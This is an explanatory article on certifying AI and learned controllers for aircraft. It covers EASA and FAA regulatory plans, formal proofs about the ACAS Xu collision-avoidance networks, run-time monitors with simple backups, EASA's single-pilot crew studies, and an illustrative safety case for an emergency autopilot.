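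In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. It favours starting with low-risk uses and building on experience. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for developing aviation products that contain machine learning.

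| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposal, 2025 | Levels 1 and 2, with models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data | Level 3, reinforcement learning and generative AI |
| EASA's draft concept paper, June 2026 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and AI based on explicit logic | Binding rules, since it is guidance |
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | Principles and planned work for both learned and learning AI | Detailed requirements for approval |
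| First issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard | Models trained on labelled examples and fixed before use | Reinforcement learning and learning in flight |

Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* confirms that EASA intends to extend the proposal to reinforcement learning and generative systems later. For now, it excludes the controller that flew the X-62A fighter and the language models tested on cockpit emergencies. The controller that learned in flight on the Citation is further from approval, because the regulator would be approving a method of learning, and nobody knows before take-off what the controller will learn.

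EASA's draft concept paper (2026) moves towards full autonomy. Its Level 3 could allow operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Comments on the draft closed in August. The EU's general AI law leaves civil aviation mainly to aviation's own rules (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), so it will not fill the remaining gaps by itself.

Most AI products for the cockpit are still assistants. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September, helps crews compare options and identify what is uncertain. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, told pilots that they remain the decision-makers. Such a system could help with diagnosis and planning, and could probably meet the proposed rules much sooner than one that flies the aircraft.

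All these approaches rely on a declared operating domain, the conditions in which the developer says the system will work. Developers choose training data and tests to cover that domain. An unanticipated emergency is by definition outside it, so a system could meet every proposed requirement without any evidence that it would work in such an emergency.

### Proving what a small network will do

For some networks, mathematics can replace part of the missing traceability. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its original design looked up each instruction in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and together the networks took up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance to the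 other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A calculation with two such units shows how a proof works:

*y* = 2 × max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1)

Suppose engineers need to know that *y* is never negative. If *x* is below 0, both terms are zero, so *y* is zero. Between 0 and 1, *y* equals 2*x*. Above 1, it equals *x* + 1. *y* is not negative in any of these three cases, and together they cover every possible input, which no number of tests could do.

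If each of 300 units either passes its number on or blocks it, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In 2017 Guy Katz, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at Stanford introduced Reluplex, a program that avoids checking most of these cases by splitting a unit into two cases only when necessary. They proved, for example, that 42 of the 45 networks never advise that no action is needed when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The property did not apply to the other three.

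Reluplex also found an error in one network. If the network had advised a weak left turn and the other aircraft was far above or below, the network should have either continued that advice or withdrawn it. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, and random tests might never have included that input.

The proofs apply only to the stated properties and range of inputs. They show what the network advises, and engineers need a separate model of both aircraft to show that following the advice prevents a collision. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network can give advice that is proven correct for that distance but may be wrong for the real one. A jammed control can also prevent the aircraft from following correct advice, such as to turn left.

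"Land safely after unexpected damage" is also much harder to write as a mathematical property than "do not advise inaction when another aircraft is straight ahead". The method suits small, well-defined functions, such as choosing a safe gliding speed. A language model has billions of weights and takes text as input, so the method cannot come close to proving that it always gives good advice in an emergency.

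### A simple monitor and a backup

Engineers can also let a complex program fly while a simple one, called a run-time monitor, checks it. The monitor takes over, or switches to a simple backup, when the aircraft gets too close to a limit. Engineers can then develop the monitor and backup to the strictest standard and rely less on the complex program.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has worked this way since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex program. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment when recovery is still possible, then rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

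The limit needs a margin, because the backup takes time to work:

takeover speed = lowest safe speed + (fastest loss of speed × time the backup needs)

Suppose an airliner's lowest safe gliding speed is 125 knots, the aircraft could lose at most 2 knots per second under a learned controller, and the backup needs four seconds to lower the nose and stop the loss. The monitor must then switch to the backup at 125 + 2 × 4 = 133 knots. Close to the ground, the monitor would need a different rule, because an aircraft has to slow down to land.

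If wing damage raised the lowest safe speed to 140 knots, the monitor would still not act until 133, by which time the aircraft could have stalled. The monitor could estimate the new limit in flight, but that would make it more complex and harder to verify. A false airspeed reading, as on Air France Flight 447, could also make it act too late or when nothing was wrong.

A learned system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway can use the brakes as a backup. In the air, the usual backup is an ordinary autopilot, which may be unable to fly a damaged aircraft. Monitors are therefore most useful for stopping a learned system from wrecking an undamaged one. The failure-rate rule makes this the harder requirement to meet.

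### EASA's study of flying with one pilot

The largest recent European study of what a second pilot contributes examined flights with one pilot at the controls, not AI. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of flights on which one pilot rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. According to EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, the main European manufacturers were confident that this could be as safe as current practice. EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to check that claim.

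*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how two pilots handle a series of events, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak, and examines what would change with one pilot. It draws on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Representatives of Dassault, Embraer, pilots' associations and airlines took part in one of the project's workshops, according to EASA's minutes.

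*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich over nine days in September 2024. One pilot left the cockpit, and the other then faced either a passenger's worsening illness or the loss of two hydraulic systems. When the pilot flying called for help, the colleague returned about two minutes later but was not allowed to act or join in decisions for the first 15 minutes, to represent the grogginess of someone just woken. The researchers wanted to find problems, and had too few crews to measure how often each would occur.

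In the medical case, one pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. After the hydraulic failure, workload varied widely and was sometimes high. The pilots thought one person could complete the recovery alone only if the autopilot still worked. Many also found the 15-minute rule unrealistic, which seems plausible for a captain who has just been woken for an emergency.

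The other experiment used an A320 simulator. Four-fifths of the crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting. However, the fire began only after the resting pilot was awake and back in the cockpit, so the experiment did not test the most difficult minutes, when the other pilot would be alone.

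A sleeping pilot would be slow to take over in an emergency. Published research found that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, ten times as long as Flight 1549 stayed in the air after the bird strike. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time.

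Replacing a colleague's attention is also difficult. In a 1971 study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. A computer could easily detect a pilot who stopped answering prompts, but the researchers found no equipment that matched a colleague at noticing confused behaviour, sweating or a change in skin colour. In their survey, crew members reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, and the figure includes severe tiredness, so the true rate of dangerous cases could be very different.

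The researchers concluded that manufacturers could not currently demonstrate equal safety. EASA's summary limits this conclusion to current cockpit designs and names five problems: detecting incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, missing cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as using the toilet. Manufacturers had given few details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not determine whether those systems would work.

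In a companion report, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) consider flights with only one pilot throughout. They conclude that the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself, because the pilot might collapse during take-off or landing. The pilot's main value would then be in deciding what to do when something unforeseen happened. They also state that automation cannot yet fully replace human decisions in emergencies. They did not test this claim, but most of the evidence from accidents, flight tests and simulators supports it.

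The same report cites US accident data from the 1980s. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. In 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot landed safely. These data strongly support having a backup, but they don't show that it must be human. Emergency autoland, which regulators have since approved for small aircraft, also protects against pilot incapacitation.

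### Pilots, manufacturers and the delay to 2030

Pilots' associations welcomed the findings. Juan-Carlos Lozano of the European Cockpit Association says in FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* that the push for smaller crews is commercially driven and that new technology should add to a two-pilot crew. On 6 December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign, bringing in cabin crew, controllers and engineers. Jason Ambrosi of the Air Line Pilots Association says in ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that two pilots check each other's work, share the workload and can take over from one another.

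The study supports all three of Ambrosi's points. Airbus says its proposal would benefit pilots by letting them organise their rest better. Diario Libre's *El empuje por automatizar los aviones para eliminar las posiciones de pilotos* (2026) estimates that some long-haul airlines could cut total costs by 2% to 3%. But Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign of such a change.

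In January 2025, before the final report came out, EASA moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The agency now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that would monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, and to prove its benefits with two pilots on board. Projects such as Airbus's DragonFly may remain at the research stage for some years (Dubois, *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*). The delay is useful for collecting evidence, because a system that helps two pilots can build up a record without passengers depending on it.

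### A safety case for an emergency autopilot

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. No regulator has published one for a learned emergency autopilot, but the figures below illustrate what one could contain. Suppose the system is for an airliner with two pilots, and its developers claim that at least 99% of the emergencies it covers will end in a survivable landing.

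The developers begin the case by listing the failures they claim the system can handle. These might include a total loss of thrust above 1,000 feet, one jammed control surface, and false airspeed readings, provided that electrical power and some working controls remain. This list excludes the loss of all hydraulics, which happened on United Flight 232, so the case does not support a claim that the system would have saved that flight. When a failure is outside these limits, the system should tell the pilots so and leave them in control.

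The system must then recognise the emergency in time. If it detects 99.5% of covered failures and lands safely after 99.5% of those it detects, it succeeds in about 99% of covered failures (0.995 × 0.995). Detection needs a time limit, perhaps five seconds, because Flight 1549 had only about half a minute in which it could still have reached a runway. Tests on recorded and simulated failures would show how often and how quickly the system recognises them, but not whether it can fly the aircraft afterwards.

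Hidden-failure trials test the system from the first wrong reading to the landing, using failures that an independent team has kept secret. Enough successes would prove the claimed rate for the set of failures the team drew from, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Some trials should go outside the stated range to check that the system detects when it is beyond its limits.

Engineers can check the simulator by flying a real aircraft with simulated damage. They could freeze a control surface through software, as NASA did on its F-15, or set the engines to produce no useful thrust, with test pilots ready to take over. They should record the simulator's predictions before flying. Twenty flights are too few to establish a 99% success rate, but they can reveal errors in the simulator. If the aircraft rolls twice as fast as predicted in one of them, the results of thousands of simulated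 landings become doubtful. If the predictions hold, the simulator can be trusted for damage of that kind and severity, but not for a different kind, such as a missing wing tip.

Airline crews with ordinary training should face the same failures. Suppose that, out of 100 failures, the machine survives 92, the crews survive 80, and both survive 77. That leaves 15 that only the machine survives and three that only the crews survive. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the machine would happen by chance only about four times in 1,000. This would be good evidence that the machine is better on average, even though 92% falls short of the developers' claim. The three failures that only the crews survived would show when pilots should keep control.

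The crews should also face false takeovers, in which the autopilot takes control of a healthy aircraft. If they recover from 99 out of 100, false takeovers must happen no more than once every 10 million hours to keep the resulting accidents to one per billion hours.

Developers can measure how often the system would take over by mistake by running it silently on ordinary flights, with no connection to the controls. Showing a rate below one in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without a false alarm. Ten thousand airliners flying ten hours a day would complete that in 300 days. If the developers then changed the software, they could replay the recorded sensor data through the new version instead of starting again, because the silent system never affected the flights. This evidence would cover false alarms and the detection of real malfunctions, but not landing.

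Once regulators approve the system, airlines should report every activation, including those that pilots cancel, and every emergency that the system misses. These reports can quickly show that an assumption was wrong, for example if false takeovers are common or pilots often cancel correct ones. Confirming the 99% figure would take far longer, because at one covered failure per 10 million hours the same fleet would need about 80 years to have 299 such failures. An independent body should investigate each case and publish its findings, which nobody appears to have done for the King Air landing in Colorado. The reports should also include emergencies outside the stated range, so that developers can cover them in the next version and testers can include them in the next set of hidden failures.
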